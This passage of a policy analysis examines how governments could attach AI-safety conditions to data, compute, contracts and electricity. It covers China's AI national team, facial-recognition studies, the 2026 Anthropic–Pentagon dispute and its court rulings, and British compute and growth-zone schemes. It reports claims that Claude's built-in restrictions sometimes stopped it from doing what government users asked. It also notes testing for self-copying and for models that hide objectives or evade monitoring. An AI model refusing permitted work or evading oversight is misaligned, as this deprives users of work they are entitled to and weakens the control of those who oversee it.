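The 2023 measures also leave a large gap because they exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without any assessment under the measures.

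### Did team members get easier treatment?

Angela Zhang's central claim is that the 2023 measures are less strict than they look. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have made providers responsible for ensuring that their models' output was true and accurate. The final version, published three months later, calls for appropriate measures instead. It also omits the draft's three-month deadline for adjusting a model to stop it from producing illegal content.

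Zhang attributes the changes to bargaining between the CAC and departments that wanted the industry to grow. The economy was weak, and US export controls were restricting the supply of chips. The government also invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and bought from them, so it was reluctant to impose strict rules.

This leniency applied to the whole industry, so it is weak evidence that the team received special treatment. Start-ups outside the team may have gained more than Baidu, since they had fewer lawyers to deal with the stricter draft.

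Membership did not protect companies when policy changed. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's view that Chinese regulation cycles from loose to suddenly strict and back to loose. Alibaba and Tencent expanded freely for years and then received antitrust penalties in 2020. That November, the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The crackdown later spread to private tutoring, the business of another team member, TAL Education.

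Local governments relaxed rules for particular companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe how Wuhan let Baidu run commercial driverless taxis from 2022, although China had no national law on liability for their crashes. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, the year one collided with a pedestrian. Shaanxi province let JD.com test delivery drones in 2017, well before national approval and two years before the company joined the team. Shenzhen was similarly lenient with Meituan, a food-delivery company that is not on Cheng and Lim's list of team members. Meituan began commercial drone trials there in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023.

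These few cases suggest that cities made exceptions for companies whose investment they wanted, whether or not the companies belonged to the team. Such exceptions could still do harm. Angela Zhang (2023) warned in a newspaper article that shielding large technology companies from accountability could entrench their dominance and eventually stifle innovation.

### What surveillance data was worth

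The best evidence on the value of public data comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese companies produce more software for private customers after gaining access to government data. A company that analyses street video for the police might use what it learns to build a system that tracks shoppers. But government work could also take up engineers' time and leave the company with fewer commercial products.

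The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that involved at least one of these companies. They measured software output using official registration records and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

The researchers could not observe how much data each contract supplied, so they used surveillance cameras as a stand-in. A contract with a public security agency, such as a police department, counted as data-rich if the local area had more newly bought cameras per person than the median. By this measure, 387 companies started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-poor one.

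The economists then compared each company's output before and after its first public security contract, and compared the change between the two groups. Because every company in the comparison had won such a contract, the method removes benefits that all these contracts bring, such as prestige. The equation is

y<sub>it</sub> = Σ<sub>T</sub> β<sub>1T</sub>T<sub>it</sub>Data<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>T</sub> β<sub>2T</sub>T<sub>it</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

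y is the number of commercial products that company i had released by half-year t. T is the number of half-years t falls before or after the company's first contract, and Data is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-poor. α and γ remove industry-wide trends and lasting differences between companies, and ε is the error term. β<sub>2</sub> measures the change after a data-poor contract, and β<sub>1</sub> measures the extra change after a data-rich one. The table gives the results three years after the contract.

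| Increase in software products | Data-poor contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For commercial customers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| For government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The extra 1.9 commercial products (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) are a 20.2% increase over the pre-contract level. Beraja and colleagues estimate that government output rose by 51.9%.

Companies that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, so they might have grown faster anyway. But before the contracts, their output had followed a similar path to the other group's. The result also held when the economists controlled for each company's age, funding and earlier output, and when they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai or from a company's home province, where political connections might have helped.

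Cheng and Lim doubt that companies are free to reuse government data. In one contract they examined, Yitu, a team member, supplied facial recognition to a railway police bureau. Yitu had to return the data, delete its own copies and hand over the source code of anything it built specially for the bureau. In a contract for government cloud services in Sichuan, Huawei faced a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it kept any data. Cheng and Lim think that companies innovate after winning contracts because the government pays them to customise products, and that these companies train their systems on data from other sources.

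Customisation could explain why government work in general leads to more software, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between data-rich and data-poor contracts, which remained after Beraja and colleagues allowed for each contract's size and tasks. Engineers can also carry skills from one project to the next after deleting the data. Still, two contracts out of thousands can't show what usually happened, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that companies may have had undisclosed arrangements. The camera measure shows only where data was plentiful, so it can't establish what companies did with it.

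More companies bid for the data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices. Beraja and colleagues mention this as a sign that stronger companies sought out such work, but it also suggests that the government had room to bargain. Instead of lower prices, it could perhaps have asked for independent accuracy tests or limits on resale.

The study does not show whether such conditions would have worked. Beraja and colleagues counted products but did not measure how often the software misidentified people or how customers misused it. They also did not put a price on the data, so their results do not show how costly a safety duty the companies would have accepted. They warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new competitors.

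The Huawei contract does show that Chinese officials can write strict terms when they care about the outcome. If Huawei failed to report a major security incident promptly or refused to cooperate with the investigation, it would have to refund everything it had received and pay a further 20% of the contract's value. The refund term, which protected the government's own data, is a clawback, meaning the grantor can recover what it has already given if the recipient breaks a condition.

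The exchange may even have left the public worse off. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases suppressed later unrest. The companies gave the state political control, which it valued highly.

### Today's leading laboratories

Most of the companies now leading Chinese AI did not come from the team. Alibaba is on the list of fifteen members that Cheng and Lim compiled in December 2024, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not founded until 2023, after the ministry chose the original members.

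Language models also depend less on data that the state controls. Cheng and Lim report that DeepSeek used public web pages and datasets, none of which the government restricted. Offering official records therefore gives a government less leverage over language-model developers than street video gave it over facial-recognition companies.

Computing power is a more attractive offer, and local governments in China subsidise it. In February 2024, Guizhou province issued rules for vouchers that companies can use towards the cost of computing time. Shenzhen allocates up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year to the development and training of AI models, plus up to 200 million yuan to help businesses use them.

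State investors also buy shares. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025. A fund controlled by the CAC has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, according to Cheng and Lim. Such "golden shares" are often only 1% of a company but can carry a board seat and a veto over major decisions. They give the regulator influence inside companies it regulates and a financial interest in their success.

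The conditions on this support seem mostly industrial. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres. Only those using Chinese chips qualified, which helped chipmakers such as Huawei. Cheaper power is valuable enough that officials could have attached safety duties to it as well.

Chinese developers have made safety promises separately from any of these benefits. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The testing includes red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An update in July 2025 called for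 more work on how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

The commitments are voluntary, and none of the promises that James Zhang and colleagues quote sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. A framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can lead a developer to halt development or release. But companies are free to ignore it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

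James Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and a written policy on what a developer will do if a model fails them. The CAC could add both to its existing assessment. Developers must already pass that assessment to reach the Chinese public, so the government would not have to offer them anything new.

### Patient records and federal science data

A well-known British data deal shows the risk of a public body giving access first and settling the terms later. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind received the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had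 not properly told patients how it would use their records.

The regulator had the trust promise to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit, but did not fine it. DeepMind faced no penalty, because the law made the trust responsible for the data. DeepMind therefore had less to lose from a breach than the trust, even though it gained from the privilege the trust had granted. A contract could have corrected this by giving DeepMind access to the records only after a privacy assessment.

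The United States has set more conditions from the start. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data with its national laboratories' supercomputers. By the end of the year, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

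Under the order, the department must vet outside users, set cybersecurity standards for them, and make them comply with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. It must also settle who owns any inventions. These terms protect federal data and computers, but the order does not require a company to test its own commercial models for dangerous abilities in return for access.

Such a condition would be easiest to enforce if companies had to use the data on government machines, where the department could cut off their access in the middle of a project.

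## Defence contracts: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can ask far more of a supplier than China's science ministry asked of its national team. It can vet the supplier's staff, test its products and cancel its work. But in 2026 the department used its buying power to demand that AI developers lift limits on military use of their models. Anthropic refused to lift two of its limits, and the department excluded it from defence work.

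### What a defence contract requires

A company needs a security clearance to support classified projects. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute. In June 2025 officials also authorised Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to handle sensitive but unclassified data on government cloud systems.

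The department and the cloud companies that host Claude both test each new version before anyone can use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with set baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Government auditors can inspect many contractors' records, mostly to check costs. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty. That liability could deter a developer from lying about its safety tests, but only if the contract made payment depend on the tests.

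The government can also stop doing business with a company. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the company's other lawsuit, lists the ordinary ways. Officials can end a contract whenever that serves the government's interest or if the company breaches it, order work to stop, or decline to give new work to a company with a poor record on integrity. In extreme cases they can debar a company, which means banning it from federal contracts. They must first give it notice and a chance to respond, and they may not use debarment as a punishment.

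Most of these duties apply to the service the government buys and have little effect on the rest of the developer's business.

| Duty | What it covers | Does it reach the model the public uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | The company's premises and staff | Partly, if the same people and buildings handle both |
| Cloud authorisation | The systems on which the government runs the model | No |
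| Testing before deployment | Each version the government plans to run | Only if the public gets the same version |
| Audits and false-claims penalties | Costs, invoices and statements made to obtain payment | Only if the contract requires statements about it |
| Termination | The contract | No |

Anthropic makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Because the models are separate, a developer could fix a fault that the department found in the government model and leave the same fault in the public one.

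### The July 2025 agreements

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025, like those of Google, OpenAI and xAI, let the Pentagon spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that amount. Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

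Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude.

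### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules. If so, a clause allowing every lawful use would permit a great deal of surveillance. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

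On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy with a memorandum instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, kept exchanging draft terms by email while both sides argued their case in public.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later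 pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

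The formal letters, dated 3 March, were narrower. They cited two statutes and excluded Anthropic's products from covered defence work, but contractors could still use Claude for their other customers, as Mayer Brown explained. No American company had ever received such a designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they did not reach one.

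### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each statute has its own route to judicial review. Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the statutes, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of having a court manage military AI purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

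Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated the statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit sided with the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This decision and Lin's ruling can both stand because they concern different actions. The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

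Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

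### Why the judges disagreed

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. The one Lin considered, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin took this to mean covert attacks, and reasoned that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description.

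The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" neutrally, as operating or controlling something skilfully. He concluded that whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, not why, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a developer that limits what the military can do with its model may be a supply-chain risk even if it is completely honest about them.

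Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at hostile actors who use deception, and found support in its legislative history, where the examples before Congress were Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit would become a risk once the department judged the limit unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

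Henderson's reading seems to fit the statute better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and its neutral meaning would cover a lot of ordinary business. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But the majority's view has some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that some of the others might not require malice.

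The judges also emphasised different facts. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin saw this change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Another sign was that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

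Katsas was more concerned with how the model behaves. At the May hearing, he suggested that, setting aside the harsh rhetoric about Anthropic and the supposed kill switch, the department would still have an unpredictable model to worry about, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His opinion noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as reported in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and gave it little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

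On free speech, Lin stressed the timing and the language. The department had accepted the two bans for about two years without calling Anthropic a security risk. The penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. But Lin was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, not only a designation. A ban that covers civilian agencies and private business is stronger evidence of a wish to punish than a decision about the department's own software.

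They also disagreed about procedure. The 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days to respond before it loses any work, with an exception for urgent threats. Anthropic argued that there was no emergency because the department had long known about the bans and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The majority nevertheless found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Lin, applying the older statute, found that it had received neither before the penalties took effect.

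Politics may have played some part. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted, and Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

### The Pentagon's case

The president answers to voters for how the armed forces fight, and nobody elected Amodei. If the public wants to forbid a military use of AI, Congress can pass a law that the department must obey. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from officials voters can remove. Katsas and Rao accepted a version of this argument, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

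Limits that work under pressure are also hard to write. An intelligence officer would have to judge whether a search through a large database counted as mass surveillance, and Anthropic might judge differently. A commander under attack can't wait for Anthropic to answer a call, but according to Michael, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

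Restrictions trained into a model could be more dangerous than written promises, because they can take effect without any human decision. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an important operation to fail. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court that Anthropic might well add new red lines. Because Anthropic keeps replacing its models, the department could come to depend on one version and then find that the next refuses some of the same work.

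The department argued that cancelling its own agreement would not have been enough, because other contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but judges should give more weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

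These are strong reasons for the military to choose a supplier with fewer restrictions, but weaker reasons for the wider measures. A civilian agency that uses Claude to summarise documents doesn't endanger a military operation. The government never defended Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

### Anthropic's reply

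Anthropic agrees that the department can buy from whomever it likes, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. It objects to the penalty, and thinks the two sides should simply have stopped working together if they could not agree.

The company also denies that it ever had a veto. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael wrote in his memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. But Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Anthropic added in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms and interfered later, instead of arguing about them in public.

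The technical part of this defence is persuasive, but it shows how little protection the two bans gave. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, so it had almost no chance of detecting a breach itself and had to rely on the department's good faith or on an insider willing to report one. The bans may still have helped by giving officers and government lawyers a written reason to object.

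### Why other contractors are worried

The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, fears that the D.C. Circuit has turned a safeguard against foreign spies into a means of pressuring suppliers. A software company can't easily predict which of its licence terms the department will later find unreasonable. The department accepted Anthropic's bans when it signed the July 2025 agreement, then treated them as grounds for exclusion eight months later.

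Excluding a company also affects the contractors that use its products. Once the government issues a formal exclusion order under the 2018 law, a contractor must check whether it has used the banned product in its government work. It must report any use within three business days and describe its corrective plans within ten, according to Mayer Brown. Many firms will find it simpler to drop the product. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the events of February and March. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported.

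Contractors are also likely to become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. This could be bad for safety. A developer that discovers its model is unreliable at identifying targets ought to tell the military plainly, and perhaps refuse to supply it for that purpose, but it now has a reason to say less.

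### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum covered all of the department's contracts for AI services, so it applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. He said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they resisted less, but he was negotiating at the time and had reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of making false statements about the deal. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work.

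An any-lawful-use clause leaves legal limits in place. The department's own lawyers would normally interpret those limits first, and the developer has no say in the interpretation. Courts and Congress can correct the lawyers, but they may not hear about a classified programme for years.

A safety layer could be more effective if it were software that blocked certain requests, because it would work without anyone having to detect a breach. But if the department ran the software on a classified network, the developer might not know whether it was still switched on. A layer that the department could not switch off would raise a legal problem, because built-in restrictions were among the things the D.C. Circuit counted against Claude. Under that ruling, the limits a developer can best enforce are also the most likely to get the developer excluded.

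### Who had the leverage

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the agreement was worth at most 0.6% of its recent revenue. The designation threatened far more, including at least half of its revenue from defence-related customers, but Anthropic considered the two limits essential to its founding purpose.

The department had less power over Anthropic than its public statements implied, because parts of the government still wanted Claude. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. In April, soon after the department declared Anthropic an unacceptable risk, its own National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

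The department could still get models for any lawful use without Anthropic's agreement if its three other suppliers were as willing as Hegseth claimed. A buyer with several competing suppliers can remove a safety limit from its own purchases unless every capable supplier insists on it.

### Could the same tool raise safety?

A government that wanted safer AI could copy much of Hegseth's method. He changed the required terms for all of the department's AI contracts with one memorandum and no vote in Congress. A later secretary could use the same power to require developers to report incidents, protect their model weights, or fix dangerous behaviour before deployment. Testing would be the easiest place to start, because the department already examines each new version of Claude and could add tests for whether a model hides its objectives or evades monitoring.

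Competition among suppliers would then help safety, but these tests would cover only the models that the government buys. To cover other models, the department would have to buy only from developers that test all their models, including those they sell to the public or use internally. Testing them all would cost a developer much more, and a contract this small would not cover that cost. Later sections discuss how far American law lets an agency impose such conditions.

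The threat of exclusion is more powerful than the contract, and the D.C. Circuit's broad reading might let a safety-minded secretary use it. If motive doesn't matter, the department could perhaps exclude a developer whose careless training had produced an unpredictable model. But the statute protects the government's own systems, so it would be a poor fit for a model that works perfectly for the army but also helps a member of the public make a biological weapon. Expanding this power could also be dangerous. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model, so a secretary could make much the same accusation against any developer he disliked.

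Procurement is least useful when the danger comes from the buyer. Anthropic's two bans were meant to stop the government from misusing AI, and a department that wants to be free of such limits won't write them into its contracts. Congress could impose these limits by law, which would bind the department whichever company it bought from.

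## Computing power, land and chips: British and American offers

The Pentagon was buying finished models, so its terms applied only to the models it used. Governments can also supply what developers need before they have a model to sell, such as computing time, land with a power connection, and permission to export advanced chips. Britain gives away computing time and helps companies build data centres faster, and asks for very little on AI safety in return. In January 2025 the United States offered federal land under a far more explicit exchange, but withdrew the offer before any developer had built there.

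### Free time on British supercomputers

Universities, researchers and smaller companies can use Britain's public AI supercomputers for free through the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government has also put £36 million into a new Cambridge machine to raise the centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith as Cambridge's contribution. Ministers have committed £2 billion to expanding the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

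The government measures awards in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). It offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI in an open call that closed in July 2026. A separate government programme, Sovereign AI, invests in British start-ups and gives some of them computing time. In areas called AI Growth Zones, the government helps private companies build large data centres.

| | Open call, 2026 | Sovereign AI | AI Growth Zones |
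|---|---|---|---|
| What the state offers | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours per project | Up to 1 million GPU hours per start-up, plus investment, contracts and visa costs | Priority for grid connections, planning help and cheaper electricity |
| Who may apply | UK-based researchers and developers in universities, companies and public bodies | Start-ups doing substantial AI research in Britain | Local authorities, data-centre developers and energy firms |
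| Basis for choosing | Scientific promise, ambition, need for the machine, and responsible research | Strategic relevance, route to growth, technical quality and need for computing power | Power, water, land, planning, delivery and local benefits |
| Safety or security terms | A plan for handling ethical issues, plus the machine's terms of use | Background checks and compliance with existing law | None concerning AI models |

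Under the UK government's *AI open access call*, each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, with rules that kept the scores they gave from affecting their own ranking. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose between good ones. Responsible research was one of four criteria, but the applicants judging it were unlikely to be specialists in AI risk.

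Winners must also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, which require users to obey export controls and national-security law, send and receive data only from approved locations, and run AI in line with government guidance. Users must also give the university any information about their work that it requests to check compliance. The university can suspend users who appear to be breaking the terms, and it can stop a running program to protect the system or other users.

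These are unusually good tools for enforcement because the university can see what happens on its own machine and loses almost nothing by cutting off one user. But the main terms do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights afterwards. They forbid commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public. This openness is a sensible condition for publicly funded science, but it could work against safety if a project produced a model that criminals could misuse.

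Sovereign AI asks for even less on safety. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, the companies it supports undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. It does pay for safety work directly through its £180 million procurement scheme, where one of the first four challenges is for start-ups to develop ways of managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This work could produce useful tools, but it places no safety obligations on the other companies that receive computing time.

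### Who needs public computing time

Sovereign AI received over 200 applications from start-ups for this privilege in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran without a break. The government responded by doubling the computing time available to these start-ups. With so much demand, it could require a safety plan from each winner and probably still have plenty of good candidates.

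The largest laboratories have far more computing power than Britain could lend them. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to a million AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so the agreement would give Anthropic more than 200 times as much power. Britain's technology secretary has said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

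At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the largest award in the open call would be worth $3.5 million, about what Anthropic took in every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. That would not cover the cost of even a minor delay to one of Anthropic's releases.

Nor could a winner train a frontier model with it. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the largest award provides

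1.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a common threshold in proposals for oversight, would take all of Isambard-AI about 17 months.

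Free computing time therefore gives Britain the most leverage over developers whose general-purpose models are the least likely to be dangerous. Biology may be an exception. The open call lists engineering biology as a priority, and a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses could be misused even though it needs much less computing power than a leading chatbot. The government could cheaply enforce a duty to have such models checked before publication, and most academics could not easily find the same computing time elsewhere.

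### Faster power for data centres

Electricity is a more valuable offer to a frontier developer. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promises to reserve grid capacity for data centres in the zones and to give them priority when another project leaves the queue. Ministers can take over planning decisions from the local authority. The government expects the whole package to bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

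From April 2027, data centres in some zones are also due to pay less for electricity. The discount will be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the north-east of England, where extra demand would make better use of the grid. The government estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year. That is about 30 times the value of the largest award in the open call, and earlier access to power could be worth far more.

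The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* requires a site to have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, 100 acres of land, and planning permission or a credible plan to get it by 2028. Applicants also need letters of support from local authorities, and officials look favourably on jobs, training and low-carbon energy. The document does not require applicants to say how the companies using the data centre will test their models or protect the weights.

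Adding such a condition would take some care, because the applicant is often a property developer or an energy firm with no AI models of its own. The government would have to require the applicant to write the safety duty into its contract with each AI company that rents space. Local authorities might also resist enforcement, because a council would lose money if a data centre closed over a safety breach. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which the government estimates at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

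The electricity discount would be the best benefit to tie a safety duty to, because the data centre receives it every month and the state could stop paying it without closing the site. When the government announced the discount, it left the details to a consultation.

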